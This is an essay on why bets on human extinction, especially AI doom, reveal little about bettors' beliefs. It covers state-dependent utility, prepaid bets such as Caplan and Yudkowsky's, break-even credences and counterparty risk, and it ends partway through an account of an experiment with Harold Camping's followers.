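# How to bet on the end of the world, and what markets say about it

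## What a bet is supposed to show, and why the end of the world interferes

A bet on the end of the world is a wager, loan or market position whose outcome depends on whether humanity still exists on a set date. Anyone can announce a probability of catastrophe without risking anything. Most recent examples concern artificial intelligence. Lohn observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that there is little empirical evidence to go on, and experts often offer a best guess instead. A bet looks like a check on such guesses, because a person who is wrong loses money. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox announces a wager with the economist Robin Hanson about which kind of machine intelligence will dominate first, and states the usual assumption that betting on the future is a good way to find out what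 people really believe.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out by 2050, and a friend who finds this absurd offers her an even-money bet of $100. If humanity survives, she pays him $100. If humanity dies out, he owes her $100, but nobody will be alive to pay or collect it. By her own estimate, the bet is worth minus $50 to her. Longer odds do not help, because she could not collect even if he promised a million dollars against her $100. She would refuse whether she put the chance of extinction at 1%, 50% or 99%, so her friend cannot infer her estimate from her refusal.

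The friend's side of the bet has the same defect, though people notice it less often. The friend, who bets against the catastrophe, is the optimist, and the other party is the pessimist. The optimist collects if the world survives and never pays if it doesn't. Even a man who thought extinction was 90% likely would do well to take the optimist's side, because he would have a 10% chance of winning $100 and no chance of losing money he would be alive to miss. So neither the optimist's eagerness to bet nor the pessimist's reluctance shows how likely they think the catastrophe is.

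### From odds to a probability

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and for most claims a bet measures it fairly well. Suppose a bookmaker offers a customer a bet in which she wins $75 if it rains on Saturday and loses $25 if it stays dry. She breaks even on average if the probability of rain, p, satisfies p × 75 = (1 − p) × 25, which makes p 25%. If she accepts the bet, her credence in rain is probably at least 25%; if she refuses, it is probably lower. To get the number itself, the bookmaker varies the offer until he finds the worst odds she will take. If she stands to win W and lose L at those odds, her credence is L / (L + W).

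In *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926) called betting the old-established way of measuring belief. He thought it fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many, and because some people enjoy the excitement of betting while others dislike it. Small stakes reduce the problem with the value of money, but then people may not bother to bet. He also worried that offering a bet might change the opinion it was supposed to measure, much as introducing a charge to measure an electric field disturbs the field.

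Prediction markets use the same arithmetic with many bettors at once. A "yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 34 cents implies a probability of about 34%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that prices implied a 34% chance on Polymarket and a 32% chance on Kalshi that 2026 would become the hottest year on record, while the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%. It makes sense to compare these figures partly because whether 2026 turns out hottest or second hottest has little effect on anyone's ability to spend the winnings.

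### Four jobs, and what happens to each

People use bets for four purposes: to make the bettor careful, to show others how likely she thinks an event is, to pool information from many people, and to earn money. These purposes usually go together, but a terminal catastrophe, meaning an event after which nobody can collect or enjoy a payoff, interferes with them in different ways.

The first purpose of a bet to fail is earning money, though it fails only for the pessimist, who can't spend her winnings if the world ends. The optimist can still profit in the ordinary way. If he pays her in advance, she can enjoy the money too, which is the idea behind the prepaid bet.

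A bet on the end of the world only partly encourages careful thinking. A pessimist who talked herself into an exaggerated credence and signed the plain $100 bet would lose $100 when the date passed, so the bet does punish overclaiming. But it offers her no reward for being right, so the sensible response is to decline it rather than think harder. The optimist has no reason to be careful, since he never has to pay for being wrong.

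A bet on the end of the world is almost useless for showing others one's credence. A pessimist's willingness to sign a bet she can only lose is weak evidence that she is sincere. Suppose she must pay $100 if the world survives. With a credence of 50% in the end of the world, she expects to lose $50, while a publicity-seeker with a credence of 1% expects to lose $99. That $49 difference is a weak basis for distinguishing the two.

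Bets on the end of the world fail to pool information because pooling depends on informed people expecting a profit. Scott Alexander points out in *Mantic Monday* that insider trading in ordinary markets hurts the other traders but helps anyone who wants an accurate price. But the insider has to want to trade. Someone with private and conclusive evidence that humanity would die out next year would have no reason to buy a contract that pays if it does, and everyone else could sell that contract without fear of ever paying. The price would stay near zero whatever the traders believed.

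People can still bet on disasters in general. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* lists questions Americans can already bet on, including whether a Category 5 hurricane will strike the United States before 2027 and whether a megaquake will occur by a set date. She has moral objections to these markets, but they do settle. After a hurricane, people, property and contracts remain, so a winner can spend what she wins. The question is how the odds change as a disaster gets worse.

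### Probability multiplied by the value of money

Money is worth different amounts in different outcomes. Economists call this state-dependent utility, a "state" being one way the world might turn out. Write v(doom) for the value to the bettor of an extra dollar if the catastrophe happens, and v(survival) for its value if it does not. For stakes small enough to leave those values unchanged, the pessimist accepts a bet when

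p · v(doom) · W is greater than (1 − p) · v(survival) · L.

Her credence p never appears alone. It always comes multiplied by v(doom), and the odds she will accept reveal only the product, set against (1 − p) · v(survival). An onlooker who forgets this and applies the bookmaker's formula will work out an apparent credence of

p · v(doom) / [p · v(doom) + (1 − p) · v(survival)].

When v(survival) and v(doom) are equal, they cancel, and the apparent credence equals the true credence. The table keeps v(survival) at 1 and lowers v(doom).

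| v(doom) | Lowest odds a pessimist at 50% accepts | Apparent credence if the true one is 10% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 10 to 1 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0 | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The odds in the rows for 0.5 and 0.1 are distorted but still informative, because people with higher credences accept shorter odds. An onlooker who knows v(doom) can undo the distortion by dividing the apparent odds on doom by it, but the correction is only as accurate as his estimate of v(doom). A pessimist would demand 10 to 1 whether she had a credence of 50% and expected a dollar to be worth a tenth as much after the disaster, or had a credence of 9.1% and expected no change.

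In the bottom row, every credence short of certainty leads to the same refusal, and correcting for v(doom) would mean dividing zero by zero. In practice, bets stop being informative somewhat before v(doom) reaches zero. At a v(doom) of 0.001, the pessimist with a credence of 50% needs $1,000 for every dollar she risks, and at one in a million she needs $1 million. At some point she needs more than any optimist could credibly pay.

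The quantity v measures how much an extra dollar is worth, not how bad the outcome is. Extinction may be the worst thing that could happen, but a dollar is still worthless after it. v can also exceed 1. A family whose house a hurricane has destroyed needs money more than before, so a v(doom) of 2 would be reasonable, and with a true credence of 10% the family's bets would suggest 18%. This is why people buy insurance that looks overpriced, and why a survivable catastrophe can push the apparent credence up as well as down. v also depends on what the contract pays. After a banking collapse, a dollar might be worth nothing while a tin of beans was worth a good deal, so a disaster that is terminal for a bet in dollars could be survivable for a bet in beans. After extinction, no choice of currency helps, and neither does leaving the winnings to one's children, which gives money some value when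 only the bettor dies.

### Ramsey's condition

Ramsey had already seen that the event in a bet must not matter to the bettor in its own right, at least at the start. He called a proposition "ethically neutral" if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally valuable to the person. "Ethically" is misleading, since Ramsey used "good" and "bad" only for what a person wants or wants to avoid.

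He needed neutrality to fix the first point on his scale, a credence of one half. Take two prizes, one better than the other. The subject chooses between getting the better prize if p is true and the worse if it is false, or the reverse. If she does not care which way round it goes, her credence in p must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* set out the algebra. With U for the value of a prize and P for her credence, indifference means

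P · U(better) + (1 − P) · U(worse) = P · U(worse) + (1 − P) · U(better),

and since the prizes differ in value, only P = 0.5 satisfies it. The derivation assumes that each prize has the same value whether p is true or false. Put extinction in place of p and the assumption fails, because both prizes are worthless if p is true. The terms multiplied by P drop out of both sides, and what remains is (1 − P) · U(worse) = (1 − P) · U(better). No credence below 100% satisfies that. The subject always wants the better prize attached to survival, and her preference says nothing about how likely she thinks survival is.

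Ramsey required neutrality only to set up his scale of values. Once he had the scale, he could measure belief in any proposition by finding a certain outcome that the subject ranks equal to a gamble. If she is indifferent between an outcome worth 30 for certain and a gamble worth 100 if p is true and 0 if it is false, her credence in p is 30%. The values in the gamble already include how she feels about p itself. But Ramsey added in a note the assumption that, for any value on the scale, there must be some world of that value in which p is true. A hurricane can meet this condition, since some sum of money would make up for most hurricanes. The method fails for extinction because no prize, however large, could make the bettor rank a world without people equal to an ordinary good day.

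### The husband in the waiting room

The statistician Leonard Savage built the standard modern theory of how choices reveal probabilities in 1954. The economist Robert Aumann questioned it in a 1971 letter to Savage, published in 1987 (*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*), with a case that decision theorists still use. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone offers him bets to find out what chance he gives her. His life would be so different without her that a dollar would not be worth the same to him.

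In one of several versions of the Mr Smith case in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015), he would become more cautious as a widower, so each extra dollar would matter less and less to him. Baccelli models this by making the value of a sum x equal to x if his wife lives and to the square root of x if she dies. Mr Smith thinks each outcome is 50% likely. He can bet either on his wife's death or on a separate event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, he prefers to bet on the 10% event, because that bet is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 5. If the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death, because that bet is worth 1.5 and the other is worth 0.9. An observer would conclude that Mr Smith could not decide which event was likelier, even though his beliefs never changed.

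Another of Baccelli's cases comes very close to v(doom) = 0, although nobody in it dies. A foreigner asks a local expert who will win an election. The expert believes a particular candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she received afterwards. Her bets will therefore mislead anyone who reads them as forecasts.

In Savage's framework, such an event is called "null", meaning that the person does not care which payoff she would get if it happened. The theory gives null events a probability of zero. That is usually sensible, since the usual reason for not caring about a payoff is being sure that it will never come. But a pessimist who expects extinction and an optimist who thinks it impossible are both indifferent to money in that outcome, so the theory treats both as certain of survival. The zeros in the last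 row of the table arise for the same reason.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in work from 1990 that the difficulty is more general, and that checking whether a person's choices look consistent does not remove it. Their argument depends on which prize is assumed to keep the same value in every state. In a version with simple numbers, a dollar buys 100 yen in state A and 200 yen in state B, and a trader is indifferent between receiving 100 yen in A and 100 yen in B. If a yen has the same value to her in both states, she thinks A and B equally likely. If a dollar does instead, she must think B twice as likely as A, because 100 yen is worth $1 in A but only 50 cents in B. Her choices are the same in both cases, so they cannot settle whether her credence in A is a half or a third.

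Karni (1996) points out in *Probabilities and Beliefs* that the whole tradition from Ramsey to Savage infers probabilities from choices by relying on a tacit convention that money has the same value in every state. The axioms of the theory do not imply this convention, so the inferred probabilities need not be the person's beliefs. The convention does little harm in everyday betting, which is presumably why people forget about it.

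To solve this problem, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement a person's actual preferences with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the two sets to be consistent. In a much simplified form, one asks the pessimist how she would bet if she knew that the chance of a certain flood was exactly 50%. If she would then demand 10 to 1, v(flood) is 0.1. If she actually demands 90 to 1, her real credence in the flood must be 10%. This method relies on what she says she would do in a situation that nobody can put her in. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond actual choices in some such way, which is awkward for people who wanted to use bets because they distrusted what people say.

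Even this simple version of the repair doesn't work for extinction. The pessimist would still refuse every plain bet if told that the chance was exactly 50%, which gives a v(doom) of zero. But the proof only covers payoffs that arrive after the end. A bet's value is no longer zero if money changes hands beforehand, or if the bet is on a signpost (an earlier event that would make the catastrophe more or less likely).

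### What "unsolved" could mean

Calling this an unsolved problem in epistemics, the practice of forming and checking beliefs, can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often defending different claims.

The claim that no workable bet exists is true of the plain extinction bet, since no sensible pessimist will sign it. But people have signed other contracts. The economist Bryan Caplan has made two, and in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* he calls betting on the end of the world "easy" once the optimist pays first. Not everyone agrees that the pessimist gains by this. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, the announcement of one such contract, tells the pessimist that he would do better to give money to his cause now than to lock up twice the sum as security and never see it again. The claim that no bet can exist therefore looks false,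 though whether a pessimist should sign one is open to argument.

A second and more serious claim is that bets exist but none of them reveals the credence, because something else may determine the terms. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he saw his first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, which is the price of having money now instead of later. Hanson had raised the general objection ten years earlier, arguing that a bet that swaps money now for money later mostly recovers the interest rate, and that it is hard to separate people's impatience from their fear of the end. In the discussion of *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong post that treats taking out a loan as the way to bet on doom, one participant concedes that Hanson's objection looks "a bit knockdown".

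Or the complaint may be that no bet persuades an onlooker, and persuading an onlooker is a harder standard to meet. The pessimist knows roughly how short of cash she is, how she would spend an advance, and whether she enjoys the publicity, so she can allow for these things and learn something about her own credence from the terms she is willing to accept. A stranger who sees only the terms can't make those allowances, and may reasonably suspect that she wanted a cheap loan. A bet could therefore be useful to the two people who made it and still fail to settle a public argument.

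People can also bet on catastrophe through ordinary financial markets. *Betting on AI risk*, an essay on the weblog Strange Loop Canon, suggests taking positions on greater volatility, crashes in particular industries or higher interest rates. The usual instrument for betting on a crash is the put option, a contract that gains value when a share or an index falls below a set price before a set date. Whether anyone should expect to profit from such positions depends on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this hypothesis to the debate about AI and argued that a serious prospect of transformative AI, whether it turned out well or badly, would raise real interest rates. If they are right, a pessimist who sees calm markets has to explain what she knows that traders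 don't, though she can reply that their money, like hers, would be worth little after the end of the world.

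## Paying the pessimist in advance

Bostrom remarked in a footnote to *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction. That is true of any bet that pays the pessimist afterwards. Caplan thinks people who stop there give up too soon, because the bet can work if "The optimist prepays the pessimist." If the world ends, the pessimist has had extra money to spend before then. If it doesn't, she pays the optimist back with more than he gave her.

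A prepaid bet gives the pessimist her money while she can still spend it and leaves only the repayment for later. Her credence matters again, because the more likely she thinks extinction is, the less she expects to repay.

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described this kind of bet on Econlib in 2012. Someone who expects US government bonds to be worthless in a dozen years should find a person who disagrees and get $1 from him today. She keeps the dollar if she is right, and pays him the normal return plus a little extra if she is wrong. Jones thought $2 would be plenty if she could put up collateral, meaning property the other side may keep if she fails to pay, and perhaps $4 if she couldn't. He called the contract an "uninsurance policy" because she collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. He thought the hard part was whether she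 could be trusted to pay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will destroy humanity, had already proposed a version of this idea in *The Apocalypse Bet* in August 2007. Suppose one person expects the world to end in 2020 and another expects it to end in 2030. The second pays the first X dollars a year until 2020, and if the world is still there, the first pays back 2X a year until 2030. Yudkowsky thought society could use a prediction market in such contracts to estimate when an apocalypse might come. John_Maxwell records in *2007 Articles/Summaries* that Yudkowsky later decided the idea wouldn't work because of Hanson's objection about interest rates. Five years after conceding the point, Yudkowsky signed a very similar bet.

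### Three signed bets

Yudkowsky drafted the terms, and Caplan (2017) published them. Caplan paid $100 at the start of 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI outside human control) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, so Caplan wins even after a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir, but only if that heir inherits more than $200 from him. Caplan also wins if a human deliberately uses AI to end the world. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could never collect after it.

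*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Vasco Grilo, 2024) describes a second bet, a hundred times larger. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, took the pessimist's side. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice in January 2028. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that, if it arrived, the chance of doom was about 90%. Grilo guessed that the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years was about one in ten million.

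In 2026 Colbourn made another bet, with Caplan, who paid him $250. Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan says Colbourn accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky, and the money doubles in both bets. But this time Caplan doubles his money in less than four years, which he calls a much better deal for him. He adds that pessimists should think the opposite, because AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

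### The break-even credence

Whether the pessimist should accept depends on how she values money now against money later. Let R be what she repays for each dollar she receives, with inflation taken out, and let T be the number of years. The rate i is the real interest rate at which she would swap money now for money later if she were certain the world would survive. A dollar today is then worth (1 + i)^T dollars at the repayment date. Against that, she expects to repay R with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p. She breaks even when

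(1 + i)^T = (1 − p) · R,

so that

p = 1 − (1 + i)^T / R.

For the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is about 13. At a real rate of 2%, 1.02^13 is 1.29, so p is about 35%. For the 2026 bet, T is roughly 3.8, so 1.02^3.8 is 1.08 and p is about 46%. A pessimist whose credence is above p gains by signing, and so does an optimist whose credence is below p, if he uses the same interest rate and trusts her to pay.

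These two thresholds are much further apart when converted to hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Spread evenly, 35% over thirteen years is a hazard rate of about 3.3%, while 46% over 3.8 years is about 15%. Solving (1 + r)^T = R for r gives the implied borrowing rates, which are 5.5% a year above inflation for Yudkowsky and about 20% for Colbourn.

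The next table gives the break-even credence for a range of values of i. Grilo put the length of his bet at 3.67 years.

| Real rate i | Caplan and Yudkowsky (13 years) | Grilo and Colbourn (3.67 years) | Caplan and Colbourn (3.8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | below zero | 29% | 28% |
| 15% | below zero | 16% | 15% |
| 20% | below zero | 2% | 0% |

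"Below zero" means that even someone certain of survival should take the deal. An onlooker who assumes a rate of 2% will infer from Yudkowsky's signature that he gave the end of the world at least a 35% chance. But if money now was worth 6% a year to him for ordinary reasons, his signature is no evidence of how likely he thought the end of the world was.

Colbourn told commenters on the Grilo bet that he could only get loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Using that rate for i lowers the threshold for his first bet from 46% to 29%. If the 10% includes 3% inflation, the real rate is about 7% and the threshold about 36%. Correcting for his borrowing rate is shaky, though, since a pessimist may be willing to pay 10% partly because she doubts she will ever have to repay. Treating the whole 10% as ordinary impatience would then understate the fear the bet is supposed to measure.

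Even an onlooker who knows i learns only that the pessimist's credence is above the threshold. To find her credence, he would have to raise R until she refused. On the 2026 timetable and at 2%, a pessimist with a credence of 50% should promise up to $2.16 for each dollar, one at 90% up to $10.80, and one at 99% about $108. A prepaid bet can therefore tell these people apart in principle, which the plain bet could not do at any odds. In practice, Yudkowsky and Colbourn promised to repay double, and anyone with a credence above about 46% would sign a four-year bet on those terms.

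In a comment on Caplan's announcement, a user called entirelyuseless described a more demanding contract. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that combination a 1% chance. This is much harder to explain as a cheap loan. But the contract has no deadline, Yudkowsky owes nothing if nobody ever builds such a machine, and he may have agreed to it for fun because the stake was only $10.

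### Money kept aside for repayment

The formula assumes that the pessimist spends the advance and later repays it from money she would otherwise have spent then. If she saves the advance to repay it, she gets no benefit from it before the world ends. Yudkowsky pressed this point with Colbourn, and several people raised it in the discussion of Grilo's bet. The table compares each possibility with not betting, using the 2017 terms and a real return of 2%.

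| What the pessimist does | If the world ends | If it survives | When she gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends the $100 and repays from later income | $100 of extra spending | $100 more to spend early, $200 less in 2030 | Credence above 35% |
| Saves the $100 | Nothing | $71 poorer in 2030 | Never |
| Locks up $155 of her own savings as security and spends the $100 | $55 less available to spend | Loses the security, which has grown to $200 | Never, if she could have spent her savings |
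| Pledges a house she lives in and spends the $100 | $100 of extra spending, and she keeps her home | Owes $200 or risks the house | Credence above 35% |
| Gives the $100 to a cause | Whatever the gift achieved | Whatever the gift achieved, less $200 | Depends on the cause |

In the second row, her savings grow to $129 and she owes $200. She is $71 short if the world survives, and if it ends, both the savings and the debt disappear. Her credence changes how likely the loss is, but no credence gives her a gain. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the thread that such a bet "can't possibly be good" for the pessimist unless she spends the money before the repayment date or expects very high returns on investment. In the second case, she is betting on the returns. Colbourn said he expected his risky investments to more than double over the period. If they did, he could repay Grilo and keep a profit,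 but so could an investor with the same expectations who had never worried about AI.

Posting collateral leaves her worse off than spending her own savings. To receive $100 now and guarantee the $200 repayment in 2030, she must lock up $155 at 2% interest. She might reply that she was going to leave those savings alone anyway, but she could have spent $100 of them without any bet, enjoyed the same things before the end, and still had $55, which would grow to $71 by 2030. Colbourn made roughly this reply, saying he planned to hold about half his wealth for the long term because he thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would last that long. That shows he could afford to lock the money away, but he would still have done better to spend some of it directly.

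A house is different because its owner can use it while it serves as collateral. Commenters on the Econlib post noticed this in 2012. One wondered why anyone needed an uninsurance policy when a pessimist could sell everything she owned and aim to have nothing left on the last day. Another answered that she needs somewhere to live until then, and that a mortgage gives her both the house and the cash. So collateral defeats the purpose unless it is something she wants to keep using and cannot easily sell in part.

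The optimist gains in every row if the world survives and the pessimist pays, and he gains most reliably in the rows where she gains nothing.

### Whether the optimist gets paid

A pessimist benefits from the bet only if she spends the money before the predicted date. One participant in the discussion of *Betting on bad futures* (2012) argued that nobody would lend to her, because she would have nothing left by then. Others replied that she could still work off the debt, though she might go bankrupt first. Someone also suggested that expecting doom next year is itself a reason not to trust a borrower.

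This is counterparty risk, the chance that the other side of a contract does not pay. If q is the probability that she pays when the world survives, the optimist gains when

(1 − p) · q · R is greater than (1 + i)^T.

Grilo did a similar calculation. He keeps his investments in a global share fund and assumed a real return of 5% a year, which would turn €1 into €1.20 by the repayment date. Since Colbourn had promised to double the money, the bet was worthwhile if Grilo could expect to get back at least 60% of the promised repayment. He expected 90%, and he thought extinction was almost impossible, so practically all of the missing 10% must be the risk that Colbourn wouldn't pay, the same risk a bank assesses when it lends.

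The 2017 bet raised the same worry on a smaller scale. The commenter Ted Sanders thought the most important factor was whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. Another commenter, Sam, suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was linked to his belief in the danger, and expected Caplan to reassess that reliability as the risks became clearer. If Sam is right, p and q are not independent, because the people who think doom is most likely may be the least likely to plan for repayment.

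An optimist can demand a higher repayment, as Jones suggested when he doubled it from $2 to $4 for a pessimist without collateral. Doubling the repayment exactly offsets a 50% chance of default, but it deters some honest pessimists without deterring people who don't intend to pay. Over twelve years at 2%, an honest pessimist needs a credence of 37% to promise $2 and 68% to promise $4.

Colbourn considered several ways of guaranteeing payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. An escrow agent, who holds the money until the date arrives, would also have to be trustworthy, and the money would be tied up. A smart contract, a program that moves cryptocurrency when its conditions are met, would need far more collateral than the debt in case prices crashed. He preferred to offer his public reputation as security. He said he valued it more than the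 sums involved, but accepted that strangers couldn't be expected to take his word for it. Another commenter argued that someone who thought the world was nearly certain to end within four years should spend the money and worry about her reputation if she turned out to be wrong. Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that people who damage everyone else's interests for short-term gain had caused the danger.

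In a later deal, Colbourn agreed to repay in instalments. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers on AI doom*, reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for Colbourn's promise of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion people were alive on each date. Colbourn repays only one and a half times the gift, but because he repays sooner, the implied real rate is again about 20% a year. The first instalment also gives the donor an early sign of whether Colbourn will pay the second. The two sides wrote the agreement as a promise of a gift rather than a wager, hoping to make it easier to enforce, though bruce did not claim that the template guaranteed this. A catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would leave fewer than a billion alive and so release Colbourn from this promise,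 whereas Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan his $200.

### The comparison with a loan

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from ordinary borrowing, since a homeowner would not have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The same is true of any ordinary debt, so a bank that lends for thirty years is already taking the optimist's side of the bet. Sumner thought the bet made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record, but was otherwise just a loan.

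A pessimist who can borrow the same amount elsewhere should therefore compare interest rates. She would repay either debt only if the world survives, so how likely she thinks the end is doesn't affect which she should choose. At 5.5% above inflation with no collateral, Yudkowsky's bet is a fairly cheap loan. Colbourn's bets are expensive loans. Stein-Perlman calculated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years, even at high interest. Stein-Perlman added that if Colbourn couldn't borrow €10,000 or find it himself, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn would have €20,000 at the end of 2027.

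Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him, whatever he owned, because he had no stable income. His cryptocurrency loans cost about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral. That makes his choice less strange, since a person can own a lot and still be short of cash. Grilo replied more generally that a pessimist who turns down a worthwhile bet because banks offer better terms should borrow from the banks until their terms are as bad as the bet's, and then take the bet too.

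I find no flaw in that as advice, but it would leave an onlooker needing to know a great deal.

He would have to check that the pessimist had used up her cheaper credit before he could treat a 20% rate as a sign of fear. Plenty of people borrow at such rates without expecting the end of the world.

### Wealth, impatience and a joke

A change in a person's wealth before the repayment date moves the threshold even when nobody pays any interest. Suppose the value of wealth to a person is proportional to its square root, as in Baccelli's version of the Mr Smith case. Someone whose wealth stays the same needs a credence of 50% that the world will end before she agrees to take $1 now and repay $2 later. A student who has $10,000 now and expects to have $40,000 by the repayment date would accept the same bet even if she were certain of survival, because an extra dollar will be worth half as much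 to her then. A retired woman who expects to go from $40,000 to $10,000 needs a credence of 75%, because an extra dollar will be worth twice as much to her.

Colbourn resembles the student if his investments do as well as he hopes. Jones thought a person could write uninsurance only up to her net worth, so wealth also limits the size of the bet. A poor pessimist who is nearly certain of doom can bet less than a rich one with mild worries, so the total amount bet would be a bad measure of what people believe.

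In 2016 Yudkowsky lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, in order to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets and his own for losing them. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but he let readers infer that survival until 2030 seemed to him the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. That remark is probably better evidence of his outlook in 2017 than the $100.

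### Prevention and publicity

Someone in the Grilo thread asked why anyone would agree to a bet in which the pessimist pays if he is wrong and is dead if he is right. The reply was that Colbourn was using the money to prevent or delay the catastrophe. If the donation proved decisive, repaying twice as much would matter little. This also partly answers the objection about locked-up money, because a campaign can use a donation that its donor will never enjoy.

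The donation, however, makes the bet a worse measure of belief. Ignoring interest, suppose Colbourn thinks a euro does k times as much good at PauseAI today as the euro he repays would do in 2028. He breaks even when k = 2(1 − p). If k is 2 or more, he should sign at any credence. He said that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028, so the formula puts no lower limit on his credence. He presumably values early donations so highly because he thinks the danger is close, but someone who gave extinction a 5% chance and had great faith in campaigning could also sign. Someone at 99% who thought nothing could help would get no benefit from the donation and, as another commenter suggested, might prefer to spend the money on a holiday.

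Colbourn also wanted publicity. He wanted to back his beliefs with money, and said it would be a win if the attention led even one more person to take near-term AI doom as seriously as he did. The bad financial terms help with this, because a signal is convincing only if it would be costly to fake. At a real rate of 2%, a man who secretly put the chance of extinction at 1% and spent the €10,000 on himself would expect to lose about €8,400 on the Grilo bet, while one who put it at 50% would expect to gain about €700. On the 2017 terms, the faker would expect to lose only $53. One of Caplan's readers complained that such sums were trivial next to the bettors' incomes over the period, and a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* made the same point about small bets in general, which allow "cheap signaling".

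€8,400 might be a reasonable advertising budget for a campaigner, though. A critic in the Grilo thread thought it slightly bad for people to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when they hope publicity for their cause will make up for the loss, and another agreed that this makes all bets harder to interpret. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, citing a 50% chance of never having to repay. He had offered to bet up to $250,000 and said he could sell a rental house to cover the debt. Several people volunteered to bet against him, one for a six-figure sum. But most of the offers he described came from effective altruists, whose movement already includes many people worried about AI. He had hoped for an opponent who wanted AI development to speed up and thought the danger was nonsense.

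## Whether people who expect the end handle money differently

Someone who pays into a pension gives up money for decades, expecting to be alive to spend it. That is a much larger bet on survival than the $250 Caplan paid Colbourn, so sceptics look at how pessimists handle their own money. In a postscript to his 2026 announcement, Caplan wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and that people who took the view seriously obviously would.

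The psychologist Paul Bloom recalls hearing a computer science professor say at a festival that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom suspected that the professor's belief had no effect on how he lived.

According to these sceptics, anyone who really expected the end would borrow, spend and stop saving, so pessimists who do none of this can't mean what they say. This argument, if correct, discredits the professor but doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. The sceptics also assume that running down one's savings would be sensible, and that sincere people are sensible with their money. Both assumptions can be checked, and the best evidence comes from a group who thought they knew the date the world would end.

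### The May 2011 prophecy

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. God would take the saved to Heaven, and everyone else would suffer five months of disasters before He destroyed creation on 21 October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars spreading the message. If the prediction was right, money would be useless to both groups after 21 May, so v(doom) was zero.

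In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues used the date to measure how firmly Camping's followers believed him. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, and offered people a choice between $5 now and a larger sum in four weeks. For comparison, they made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect a Judgment Day but don't claim to know when it will come.

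Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls labelled with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count, with a 50% chance in one half of the experiment and a 6% chance in the other. If they counted, the researchers drew a ball. If she had circled the sum on it, she got a cheque for that amount dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, she got a $5 cheque that she could cash at once. Her choices did not affect which ball was drawn, so she did best by answering truthfully.

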